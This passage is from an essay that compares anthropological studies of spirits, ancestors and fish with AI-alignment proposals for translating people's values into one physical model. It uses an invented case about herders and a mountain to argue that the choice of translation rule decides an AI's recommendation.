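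The Guatemalan results show more clearly what a list of beings leaves out. All three groups said that there are forest spirits, so a survey of belief alone would have found them alike. But the Ladinos and the Q'eqchi' did not agree among themselves about what the spirits want, and their answers were not reliably related to how they treated the plants. A development worker quoted Q'eqchi' settlers as saying that they used the land with God's permission in the mountains they came from, but not in the lowlands. Conservation organisations ranked the plants differently again, with the timber trees, mahogany and tropical cedar, at the top. The arux rankings accounted for only 6% of the variation in theirs.

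About a generation later, Olivier Le Guen, Atran, Medin and others went back, and in *A Garden Experiment Revisited* they report on 12 younger Itza' and 13 younger Ladinos. The younger Itza' no longer agreed about what the arux favour. In their personal rankings, the older Itza' had placed mahogany about 10th out of 22 on average, while the younger ones placed it about 3rd. Yet almost everyone in the town had met an arux or knew someone who had.

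A leading Itza' expert on the forest had taken part in the earlier research, so the team could compare his answers. More than ten years later, his own ranking of the plants had barely changed, but he attributed quite different preferences to the arux. Itza' adults explained that the noise of development had driven these spirits deep into the forest, which they no longer guarded.

The researchers describe this as a shift from Descola's analogism to his naturalism. That seems wrong, because people who meet an arux in a gully behind the houses are not naturalists in his sense. The younger Itza' still recognize the spirits but no longer look to them to decide which trees to leave standing. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because over the same period the area got paved roads, Evangelical churches, salaried jobs, cattle ranchers and drug traffickers. Any of these could have raised the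 value of a mahogany tree even if people's relationship with the spirits had stayed the same.

### The same fish

In Wisconsin, Medin and his colleagues found a conflict over nature in which the two sides hardly seemed to disagree about what exists. The Menominee, a Native American people, fish on their reservation, and their mostly European American neighbours fish nearby. The two groups have clashed over Native American fishing and hunting rights.

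In *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, Medin, Ross and colleagues ran four experiments comparing Menominee and majority-culture fish experts. They used experts from both groups so that they would not mistake a difference in expertise for one in culture. The majority-culture experts tended to sort fish by biological kinship or by what anglers want, while the Menominee experts more often put together fish that share a habitat. The Menominee experts also mentioned more ways in which fish help one another. Further tests suggested that both groups knew much the same facts but that different ones came to mind first.

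Menominee and European American fishing experts valued similar fish. When they ranked 15 kinds, both groups put walleye and bluegill in their top five and gar last, although the Menominee rated trout much higher. Medin, Ross and colleagues (2006), in *Why Folkbiology Matters*, conclude that the two groups share values about fishing but organise them around different ethical principles. The Menominee have a strong rule against waste, while the European American experts emphasise catch and release. Each group greatly overestimated how much the other differed from it, and European Americans were especially wrong about the Menominee.

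An anthropologist who went looking for a clash of worlds and assumed that the Menominee must live among different fish would repeat the neighbours' mistake, though with better intentions. The difference in principles could still matter in a new case. For example, a tournament that releases every fish might satisfy one group, while the other could ask why people were disturbing fish that nobody meant to eat.

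### A test that would decide more

The nine-to-eight split among the Ngöbe makes it hard to defend the idea that each people has one ontology. Descola can accept the split, since he thinks anyone can make all four kinds of inference, but he would then have to measure which kind dominates in a people rather than infer it from their myths and institutions. The split does not undermine Holbraad's advice about concepts, but a concept that fits what diviners say during a consultation may not fit what the same people say at the clinic.

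The results also count against the view that spirits and sentient plants are mere beliefs added to a picture of the world that everyone shares. Ngöbe participants made different predictions about cases that were probably new to them, and people who were only repeating a creed would have no reason to do that. But the results don't support the claim that there are many worlds, because the predictions were about plants that a botanist can also observe, and some of the predictions were right.

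Whether one person can hold several ontologies depends on what counts as holding one. If an ontology is the set of beings a person takes for granted in practice, then someone has two if they rely on ancestors in one setting and act as though ancestors don't exist in another. The Vezo children's answers make this likely, but the adults' answers are consistent with a single ontology in which spirits survive the death of the body.

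A better experiment would tell both stories to the same people, some weeks apart and in varying order, and specify each time whether the questions concern the body or the spirit. The researcher would then show people any of their answers that seem to conflict. People with a single ontology should either explain how both answers can be true or take one back, while people who move between ontologies should stand by each answer in its own setting and see little to explain.

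The researcher could also ask whether people would accept substitutes, which none of these studies did. Suppose the sea were about to wash away the family tomb, and the government offered a larger house for the living as compensation. A Vezo man who had said after the corpse story that nothing survives death might still refuse, because his dead father would have nowhere to live.

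## The proposal to express everyone's values in one physical model

The official who offers the Vezo man a larger house has already decided what a tomb is for. An AI system that acted for many peoples would have to make such decisions all the time. Different writers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have supplied the parts of a proposal for making them well. The system would use a single physical model, which describes the world in the terms of physical science. For each thing a person values, a translation rule would specify what in the model counts as that thing. The earliest technical work concerned a single machine that learns its picture of the world was wrong.

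### One agent, two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical machine that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The machine then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, so its goal may refer to things that its new model does not contain.

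A designer could avoid the problem by giving the machine goals about its own sensor readings, which mean the same under any model. De Blanc rejects this because people want the machine to change the world, and its readings are only a stand-in for the changes they want. He proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one instead. Let U be the function that gives a value to every state of the world in the old model, and let φ map each state x of the new model to a state of the old one. The value of x is then U(φ(x)). Usually φ gives probabilities over several old states, and the value of x is the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

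De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, not on the names they give to things. Let T₀ˣ be the old model's table of how likely action x is to lead from one state to another, and A₀ its table of what the agent is likely to sense in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the new model's tables. He looks for φ, and a companion map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, that make this sum as small as possible:

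Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two A terms follow de Blanc's text rather than his printed formula, because the tables in that formula cannot be multiplied. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second table approximates the first. In the first term, φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, T₀ˣ predicts what the action does there, and φ⁻¹ translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly.

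In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program tried random starting points, improved them step by step and found several solutions. The second column shows the matches from the best of ten runs.

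| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

So the agent should go to the new right end, as de Blanc thinks most people would say. The last column applies his map to the goal of standing in the second place from the left, which he does not discuss. The middle of the corridor now gets half the full value, although the agent may never have wanted to be there. The goal of reaching the right end translates without this problem because the agent can see when it has arrived.

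De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when time runs in steps of a different size. Colthurst (2013) raised a more basic objection, that U(φ(x)) makes mathematical sense but is probably not what the agent really wants. The formula for choosing φ supports this objection because it does not include U. The procedure finds the best match for predicting events and then applies it to whatever the agent values.

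The procedure also has to match every new state with something in the old model. If the old model contained something that never existed, φ would still assign probabilities to its possible conditions, and the result would not reveal the error.

The physicist Max Tegmark gives an example of this kind in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It first encourages compassion and church attendance, but then learns that there are no souls. Tegmark concludes that only goals stated purely in physical quantities are sure to stay well defined as an AI learns more, but he knows of no such goal that anyone should want. An AI that maximised entropy, for instance, would lead to a uniform and lifeless universe. Even a goal that sounds simple is hard to specify. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online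 alignment reference work Arbital, describes a machine whose only goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. No one yet knows how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

### The happiness of ghosts

De Blanc's agent translates its own goal. In his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks how an AI could translate someone else's goal.

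People mostly value things they infer rather than sense, such as trees or the happiness of strangers. In a model of the world, these are hidden variables. People also care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants it to be there, even though they can never check. An AI that only asked people to rank pictures of possible worlds might wrongly conclude that they mind mass killings only when the graves appear in the news.

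So an AI should aim at the real thing that a person values. But Wentworth asks what it should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts. If the AI uses that person's model of the world, it will predict events badly. If it uses its own, it has no variable for ghosts. The problem is to find which things in the world, if any, the hidden variables in a person's model point to. Wentworth thinks many of them point to something. For example, examining one tree tells an observer a lot about other trees, so even an alien could recognise the pattern. He thinks the concept of a ghost probably points to nothing, and does not say what the AI should do in that case.

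A reviewer of the essay suggested that a person's model is better seen as a starting point for learning, and that the AI should start from the same model so that relying on the AI makes sense to that person. This would be fairer to someone who believes in ghosts, because the AI would give up that belief only on evidence that ought to persuade her too.

### Rescuing a value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why he thinks a value can often survive a change in its object. Imagine people who value warmth for its own sake. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks these people should conclude that heat has parts, and feel about the moving particles as they used to feel about warmth, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. By default, when X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes X's place among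 the things a person values. He offers this as advice, and admits that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent.

Re-anchoring a value in this way is easy for heat, because the particles do everything that heat did. Yudkowsky also considers people who thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, and built a moral theory on it. He thinks they should return to how they felt about warmth before they had the theory and attach that feeling to the particles, rather than look for the thing nearest to caloric, such as electricity. He recommends the same for someone who thinks an act is right because God wants it and then concludes there is no God.

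The rule therefore treats feelings that people are born with differently from theories that rest on a factual mistake. If the ancestors do not exist, the rule would probably treat a Vezo man's duties to them as part of a mistaken theory, since Vezo children seem to learn about the ancestors fairly late. An AI that followed the rule might instead serve what he felt about his dead relatives before he learned about ancestors, perhaps love or grief.

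Yudkowsky recognizes the danger of going back too far. The belief that God had created all souls equal helped people conclude that slavery was wrong, and few people today would want an AI to discard that conclusion along with the premise. He lists several rules for deciding which theories to keep but does not choose among them.

A contributor to *which values are stable under ontology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sees less difficulty. In the contributor's view, people who say they value faith in God may value the faith itself and refuse to change their minds. Otherwise they really wanted something that came with it, such as a sense of purpose, or they wanted accurate beliefs and thought their belief in God was one. The Vezo man doesn't fit any of these descriptions, because he wants something for his father.

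### Do capable minds arrive at the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if every capable mind that studied the world ended up with roughly the same concepts. Alignment researchers call this hope natural abstraction.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation is certain to exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which might be two separate portions of a gas. Each of them explains the connection between the two with a hidden variable, but not necessarily the same one. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out hers, whatever variable he uses. She can be sure of this only if hers meets two conditions:

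- Mediation: for someone who knows its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: someone who knows only X₁ can work out its value, and so can someone who knows only X₂.

The temperature of the gas approximately meets both conditions. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable has to follow from whichever he uses.

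Wentworth and Lorell would like to know whether translation is possible between people from different cultures, among other cases. Their theorem is of limited help here because it requires both parties to make the same predictions, and the Innu elders and the biologists expected opposite things from a ban on hunting. Even a family and a doctor who agree about how illness spreads between two households may not meet the theorem's second condition. If the family cannot tell an ancestor's mood from what happens in one household alone, the theorem does not guarantee that the doctor's model contains that mood in any form. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that variables of the required kind do not always exist.

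Whether minds do converge is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it by comparing AI models. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on one statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. A model represents each item as a list of numbers, so researchers can check which items it places close together. Huh and colleagues found that more capable image and language models agree more about which items are close. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

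*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the effect came from how researchers measured it. Bigger models score as more similar by chance because they use longer lists of numbers and because researchers compare many pairs of layers and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues estimated this chance similarity by shuffling which items went together. After they corrected for it, agreement about the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are near each other.

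In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction may have removed a real trend because of how it treats the best match. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers of the models, and they consider the matter open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that models come to share relations between items rather than exact distances. Shi and colleagues found that that paper's measure of larger-scale relations mostly repeats the agreement about nearest neighbours.

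*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports the most sceptical results. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical, trained language models scored 0.612 and untrained models with random settings scored 0.864, so training had made them less alike. The trained models agreed mainly in how they processed their input, and agreed most on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found that this scale, among others, gives inflated scores, so chance may explain some of the difference.

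Different models do seem to represent the same things as similar, but agreement about resemblance does not imply agreement about what exists. A Vezo elder and a town planner could agree that a tomb is more like a house than like a boat, and still disagree about whether anyone lives in it. The models might also match because they were trained on similar human writing, rather than because they capture something independent minds would find. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related point that apparent convergence on one reality may partly reflect spurious correlations.

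Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how far natural abstraction extends. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's pessimistic view a 10 to 20% chance of being right, and says that if it is, nearly all technical hopes for alignment fail. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects much less overlap for concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", and thinks human values are largely of this kind. Another participant offered marriage as a concept that doesn't depend on the thinker. Someone objected that after a Catholic annulment and a divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had.

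### From one agent to everyone

De Blanc's agent translates its own values into a new model that it has come to think is better. But when an AI restates a Vezo family's values in terms of physics, the family has not changed its mind about anything. The AI has to decide that the family is wrong about the ancestors, and then decide what should replace the ancestors in the family's values.

Yudkowsky (2004) takes this step in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that they would know "everything the AI knew". It compares acting on what people would want with that knowledge to bringing lemonade to a friend who asked for orange juice, because there is only lemonade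 in the refrigerator.

Yudkowsky even considers someone with a different ontology. Fred is a hunter-gatherer from an invented place called the Islets of Langerhans, and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky expects that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after Fred realises that such beings are a myth. This is a rescue in the sense described above. The story works because Fred gives up the myth himself and Yudkowsky's readers share the part of his wish that survives. Yudkowsky doesn't explain in this example what the AI should do if Fred mainly wanted to be celestial.

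The proposal limits when the AI may act on people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky thinks a person should act on a guess about what a friend would want only if the friend would readily agree. The AI may go further, but the harder its conclusion would be to explain to people as they are now, the less weight the AI should give it, especially as a reason to act rather than to refrain. Where people's extrapolated wishes do not agree, the AI should leave things alone. Arbital adds that nobody should attempt this with their first advanced AI. But the AI compares people's wishes only after working out what they would want if they knew what it knows, so it has already decided what exists before it checks whether they agree.

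Arbital's best defence is that people can agree on a method before they know the answer. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron could both accept an AI that works it out from the evidence. A Vezo man and an atheist might likewise agree that an AI should find out whether the ancestors exist and act accordingly. But the scientists already agree about what counts as evidence, whereas the Vezo man and the atheist may not. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that facts cannot settle some disagreements, because they are partly about which facts matter.

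Other writers come close to this proposal but do not make it. De Blanc ends by suggesting that learning how humans reinterpret their values could help build agents that maximise those values, but he does not say whose model of the world such agents should use. *The Pointers Problem* is about one user and one AI. Wentworth and Lorell discuss when two cultures could translate each other's concepts, but do not propose that a third party restate the values of both.

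In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026), Rashid Mushkani, who studies how AI systems represent public spaces in cities, rejects this step, arguing that consulting people about their values is not enough if somebody else has fixed the categories. In one project, participants proposed 634 concepts for describing public spaces, and workshops reduced them to six criteria. The researchers collected 37,710 comparisons of images and used majority votes to turn them into preferences for training a model. People preferred the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons were still neutral, perhaps because people disagreed or because a picture could not show what mattered.

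Mushkani calls it "ontological flattening" when designers turn a contested idea into a fixed category, drop the disagreement and give those affected no way to challenge the result. He accepts simplification for a limited purpose if the designers record their reasons and the dissent, and people can appeal. A single physical model for everyone would not have a limited purpose, but it could still meet the other conditions if people had a real say in the translation rules.

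### Why use one model at all?

The sea will reach the family tomb on the same day for the Vezo man, the official and a visiting physicist. If an AI used each person's own account of the world to make a separate prediction, it would give conflicting forecasts of the same flood, and people who relied on a wrong one could drown. Physics predicts such events better than any rival, whether or not the people affected have heard of it, and anyone with the equipment can check its predictions. Davidson argues that people who can understand one another must already agree about most ordinary things. This gives the proposal some further support, because a physical model has to account for those things.

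An AI also has to act in one world. It can build a sea wall or leave the tomb unprotected, but it can't do one in the family's world and the other in the government's.

These two points lead to the best argument for restating values in terms of the model. To choose between plans, the AI compares the outcomes it predicts. If nothing in those outcomes counts as the father having a home, then his home cannot affect the choice. An AI that declined to translate the value, out of respect for the family's ontology, would in practice treat the tomb as a pile of stones that some people are fond of. Political ontologists complain that officials do this. Even a crude translation rule might serve the family better than none.

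The argument shows that an AI needs one model for predicting events and some connection between that model and each thing people value, but it does not show which connection to use. The AI could count the father as housed if the stones stay together, if his son is content, or if the family has agreed to the move and carried out the proper rites. The physical model describes all three equally well. Even if it predicts where every stone will lie after the storm, someone would still have to ask the son whether his father could live there.

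## What a value keeps and loses in translation

An invented case with small numbers makes it easier to judge how much would depend on the son's answer if someone asked him.

### A mountain at peace

Some herders graze yaks below a high mountain with a glacier, and one of the things they value is that the mountain is at peace. They mean something like what Nazario Turpo meant about Ausangate. They make offerings at its springs and keep their animals off certain slopes, and they expect the mountain to look after the herds in return. The government is considering three plans: letting a company open a mine that would remove part of the summit, creating a nature reserve and moving the herders out, or leaving everything as it is.

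An AI system with an excellent model of the physical world advises the government, and recommends whichever plan has the highest total value. It has worked out that the mine is worth 6 to everyone except the herders, the reserve 4 and no change 0. It must now score each plan from 0 to 10 for the peace of the mountain. To keep the sums short, the example leaves out the herders' income and everything else they value. Both the mine and the reserve include a reassurance campaign, in which friendly officials and a well-paid ritual specialist persuade the herders that the mountain does not mind.

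The scores depend on the translation rule. Here are four candidates:

- **Nothing.** The physical model contains no mountain that can be at peace or troubled, so the value refers to nothing. Every plan scores 0.
- **Feelings.** The mountain's peace is the herders' own sense that it is at peace. The campaign works fairly well, so the mine and the reserve both score 6, and no change scores 10.
- **Rock and ice.** The mountain is at peace if its rock and ice are intact. The mine scores 0, the reserve 9 because the rangers build a few huts, and no change 10.
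- **Duties.** The mountain is at peace if the offerings and mutual duties continue. The mine scores 1 because a few people still leave offerings at the fence, the reserve 2 because elders may visit one day a year, and no change 10.

The AI then adds each score to the plan's value for everyone else.

| Translation rule | Mine | Reserve | No change | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Mine |
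| Feelings | 6 + 6 = 12 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Mine |
| Rock and ice | 6 + 0 = 6 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Reserve |
| Duties | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 10 = 10 | No change |

The physical facts are the same in every row. The mine moves the same rock, the reserve sends the same families to the same towns, and the campaign has the same effect on the same brains. The AI could know all of these facts and still not know which row to use. De Blanc's procedure would not settle this either, since it selects the match that best predicts events, regardless of what anyone wants.

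Anyone can rig numbers to get a result like this, so it should be tested with different weights on the herders' score. Suppose the AI multiplies that score by a weight *w* before adding it. The table above uses *w* = 1. Under the rock-and-ice rule, the mine totals 6, the reserve 4 + 9*w* and no change 10*w*, so the reserve wins whenever *w* is between 2/9 and 4. Under the duties rule, no change wins whenever *w* is above 2/3. Under the nothing rule, the mine always wins. So for any weight between 2/3 and 4, each of the three plans wins under at least one rule. The four rules agree only if *w* is below 2/9, which means the herders count for very little.

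An AI unsure which rule to use might average them. If it gives the four rules equal weight, the totals are 7.75 for the mine, 8.25 for the reserve and 7.5 for no change. The reserve wins narrowly, which is an odd compromise, because it removes the herders from the mountain although only one rule in four favours it. If the AI leaves out the nothing rule, no change wins by 10 to the reserve's 9.67. Someone therefore still has to choose which rules to average and how much weight to give each.

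### Who would reject which rule

Nearly every anthropologist in this debate would reject the nothing rule, though for different reasons. *The Politics of Ontology* compares the idea of a past that returns with the idea of a married bachelor, since neither makes sense until someone reworks the concepts. By the same method, an AI that defines a mountain as something that cannot be troubled should question that definition before concluding that the herders are talking about nothing.

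Blaser would call the nothing rule an example of "reasonable politics", in which officials turn every difference into a difference of perspective on one factual world. They can then rank the perspectives by how well they fit the facts, relying mainly on science to judge the fit, and ignore those at the bottom. He complains that this disqualifies people who were never competing to give the most accurate description. The herders, for example, were looking after the mountain and had not offered a rival theory of it.

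Graeber would probably agree with the AI that mountains have no wishes. But he could still reject the score of 0, because he took seriously things that have power only because people act as if they do.

The feelings rule at least gives the herders some weight, but it applies to the wrong thing. Descola would call it naturalism, because it allows an inner life only to the humans. Viveiros de Castro says that scholars who insist on a single reality usually need more and more paired terms, such as literal and metaphoric, or reality and representation. Here the rule treats the rock as reality and the peace as a representation that a campaign can change.

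A realist has good reason to reject the feelings rule too. People can want something to be the case, not only to feel that it is, as Wentworth's example of the engraved spacecraft shows. The rule also rewards the AI for changing the herders' minds. It ranks the mine above no change as soon as the campaign raises their sense of peace above 4, whatever is happening on the mountain.

Conservationists might favour the rock-and-ice rule, which seems fair because it concerns something everyone can see. Blaser describes a cosmopolitan ideal that would support it, in which both sides of a conflict should set aside their local attachments and attend to the thing that worries them both. He cites Latour's objection that people bring the things themselves to a conflict, rather than perspectives on them, so that caribou and atîku are different though related. Viveiros de Castro would add that the rule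 assumes that one word has one referent, whereas his function from bodies to referents assigns it several. The rangers and the herders may both say "peace", but the rangers mean that nobody is there, while the herders mean that the right people are there.

In Labrador, an official who judged the hunting ban by the size of the herd would have been using something like the rock-and-ice rule.

The duties rule comes closest to what de la Cadena and Blaser report from the field, and they would probably prefer it to the others. But suppose the herders make every offering, a third of the yaks die in a late snowfall, and the herders conclude that the mountain is angry. Under the rule, that year still scores 10 because the duties continued, but the herders would score it much lower. The rule counts what they do and leaves out the mountain for whose sake they do it. Watts makes a similar complaint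 about outsiders who take a lesson from Sky Woman's fall and drop the claim that she fell.

Descola would also ask what sort of duties these are. Herders who treat the mountain as a person may be able to make amends for leaving, but if the mountain has a fixed rank among others, as in Chiapas, moving the offerings elsewhere could make things worse. The AI would need to score the two cases differently, even though the offerings might look alike.

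*The Politics of Ontology* gives a reason to reject any permanent rule, even one that seems right. Every translation of this kind transforms what it translates and may disfigure it. Anthropologists should therefore "always leave a way out for the people you are describing", which means explaining them in a way that leaves open the possibility that they mean something else. For an AI, that would mean treating the duties rule as a guess that the herders can always correct.

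Viveiros de Castro would also object to the adding. He thinks only incommensurable things are worth comparing, and that "comparing the commensurable is a task for accountants, not anthropologists". By comparing he means working out how two things differ, which needs no common scale. A government does have to choose a plan, but the AI could give the minister all four rows of the table with the reasons for each, instead of one total, so that she would at least know the choice of rule was hers.

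### The same mountain in every row

So translation into a physical model is not neutral. With these numbers, whoever picks the rule has also picked the plan.

The case is no evidence that there are many worlds. Every row is about the same mountain, and the company can dig it up only once. If the mountain has wishes, the nothing rule is wrong for everyone, including the miners. If it has none, the herders are mistaken about it, and the AI still has to decide how to count what they value. A pluralist might choose the duties rule because the mountain is a person in the herders' world, while a realist might choose it because the herders have organised their lives around those duties. Since both would recommend the same plan, the recommendation doesn't support either view over the other.

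The case also does not show that the mine would be wrong. It leaves out rights, for example. *The Politics of Ontology* remarks that opposing the exploitation of Indigenous peoples does not take much anthropology, only being reasonably informed and decent. If the herders have a right to stay, that right rules out the reserve before anyone adds anything up, and the rock-and-ice rule then favours no change.

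The rule also matters less when somebody finds a better plan. Nazario Turpo thought people could still deal with a mountain that had tunnels in it. Suppose the company could reach the ore by a tunnel from the far side, and this plan scored 5 for everyone else and another 9 under every rule except the nothing rule. The tunnel would total 14 under those three rules and win each time, but under the nothing rule it would lose to the open mine by one point. An AI that looked for plans like this, or that let the parties bargain over actions without agreeing on reasons, might seldom need to choose a rule.

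### Letting the herders choose

When no such plan exists, the obvious suggestion is to let the herders pick the rule, or at least veto a bad one. They know best what they mean by "at peace", and they would suffer most from a mistake.

Researchers seldom do anything like this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues examined 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, which typically had people or other AI models pick the better of two answers that a model had written.

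The sample exaggerates this somewhat because Smart and colleagues built it from papers that cite four well-known works, most of which are about training models on human preferences. The readers also had to judge whether each paper defined value, and they agreed only about 75% of the time. But if most of these papers use preferences without explaining why, they have adopted a translation rule without discussing it. This rule is much like the feelings rule, since a campaign that changed what the herders said they preferred would change their score.

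Asking the herders would be better, but they may disagree with each other, as people in Betafo did about hail charms. Suppose some of the herding families have joined a church that denies that mountains have wishes. Those families choose the rock-and-ice rule because they love the look of the place, while the rest choose the duties rule. If the AI counts each rule in proportion to the families who chose it, the reserve wins once fewer than three families in seven choose the duties rule. The families who still make offerings would lose their mountain partly because of their neighbours' votes. Outsiders might think the herders had chosen this, even if no family wanted the reserve.

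People may also endorse in the abstract a rule they do not live by. People in Madagascar would tell Graeber that medicine could not harm anyone who did not believe in it, then list exceptions, such as medicine in one's food and really powerful love charms.

If the herders said something similar about their mountain, an AI might adopt the feelings rule and conclude that it could protect them by talking them out of their fear. It would do better to ask them about particular plans and substitutes than about rules. For example, it could ask whether it would be enough for a cousin in the next valley to make the offerings. The AI would learn more from their answer than from a vote on what "at peace" means.

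Some people may not want to take part. Blaser draws on the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, who worries about people who cannot speak for themselves in such a process, or who stay out because something else matters more to them. An elder might refuse to score the mountain from 0 to 10 because they find it insulting. If the AI treats this refusal as a missing answer, it will be left with the opinions of the people who objected least to scoring.

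A veto is more modest and probably more useful. The herders could reject the nothing rule and the feelings rule as misreadings without having to supply the correct translation. That is easier, just as Viveiros de Castro could be sure that *txai* did not mean "brother" even though no Portuguese word was quite right. But vetoing a rule is different from vetoing a plan. If the rock-and-ice rule is kept, the reserve still wins. If the herders can keep rejecting rules until their preferred plan wins, they are in effect vetoing plans, and the miners' families could fairly ask for the same power. If everyone had a veto, usually nothing would change, and the others would not get the 6 points they would have gained from the mine.

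### Health and money

Choosing a rule is also difficult for people who don't think that mountains have feelings, because physics has no variable for health either. An AI could measure health by years of life, freedom from pain or the ability to work, and these can conflict. An operation might give a violinist ten more years but leave her without feeling in her fingers. Her surgeon and her orchestra could use different sensible measures and disagree about whether the operation had made her healthier.

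Money is even harder to find in a physical model, because coins, banknotes and bank records share no physical property that makes them money. Yet nobody would suggest that an AI should score the value of money at 0. The philosopher John Searle, whom Viveiros de Castro discusses, distinguishes brute facts, such as hills and rain, from institutional facts, such as money and marriage, which exist because people treat them as existing. Graeber remarks that stockbrokers deny really believing that derivatives do things, but then act as if they believe it.

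The objection is correct, and it strengthens the case against neutral translation because everyone's values need a rule. Graeber would welcome this conclusion. He thinks anthropology is at its best when it uses an apparently exotic idea to question familiar ones, for instance by asking whether we are all totemists in some sense.

The mountain is still a harder case than money in one respect, because most people who design AI systems have never owed anything to a mountain. They do use money and get ill, so they would quickly notice a rule that scored a banknote as paper. Measures of health also usually rise and fall together, so a mediocre rule often gives the right answer, but in the mountain case the reserve scores 9 under one rule and 2 under another.

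An AI that treats the mountain's peace like money, as something that exists because people keep up a practice, settles in the designers' favour a question that the herders would dispute. This approach, which is more or less the duties rule, makes the mountain an institution. Most people who use money will admit that humans invented it, but the herders may insist that the mountain was there first and taught their ancestors to make offerings. People who disagree about the price of a yak do not have this problem, because they agree about what sort of thing a price is.

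### Predicting without valuing

The single physical model predicts what each plan will do, and people can attach any values they like to the predictions. This is why all four rows of the table can rely on the same forecast. If the herders fear that the mine will cause landslides and the model shows that it won't, they should be told, and some may then drop their objection. Correcting their beliefs first may make the translation unnecessary for a herder who cared only about landslides, but not for one who thinks he owes the mountain something.

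So the reply supports the model but not the larger proposal to restate values in its terms. The two are also harder to separate in practice than in principle. A complete physical description would include every visit to every spring, but no model that can be run is complete, so someone has to decide what to measure. A team that has already adopted the rock-and-ice rule will put its instruments on the glacier and probably not count the visits. When a herder later asks how the plan affected the offerings, the team won't be able to answer from the model.

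Blaser similarly notices that the course of the caribou conflict depends on what the parties think it is about, even though the animals are the same. They will argue about ownership if they think the conflict is over who controls a resource, and about the counts if they think it is over whose knowledge is right.

### Doing what the ministry asks

The remaining reply is that no AI should be adding up everyone's values. On this view, people should build systems that carry out particular tasks as the person asking intended, and leave larger choices to markets, governments and public pressure. Such a system would need common sense, which children acquire without any theory of ethics, rather than a definition of the good. Small errors would also do less harm than in a system that pursues a single definition as far as possible.

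Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, defends a version of this in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to cases unlike those we learned it from. For example, people who start with the same values may disagree about whether their moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs, because they extend those practices differently. They can still care a great deal that the extension be done in their own way. What counts as a mountain's peace in a physical model is a question of this kind. But Carlsmith does not conclude that an AI needs exactly the right values, because one that follows instructions and does not go rogue can often ask when it is unsure.

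This is a good answer for many tasks. The AI needs no translation rule if the ministry asks how likely each plan is to cause a landslide. But if the ministry asks which plan best serves everyone in the valley, the AI has to use one of the four rules, find another, or ask which to use.

The herders and the ministry cannot use common sense to choose the rule, because they have different ideas of what is obvious. Viveiros de Castro says anthropology exists only because what we call common sense is not common. An engineer who hears "leave the mountain at peace" may think of fences, while a herder would think of going up with butter and grain.

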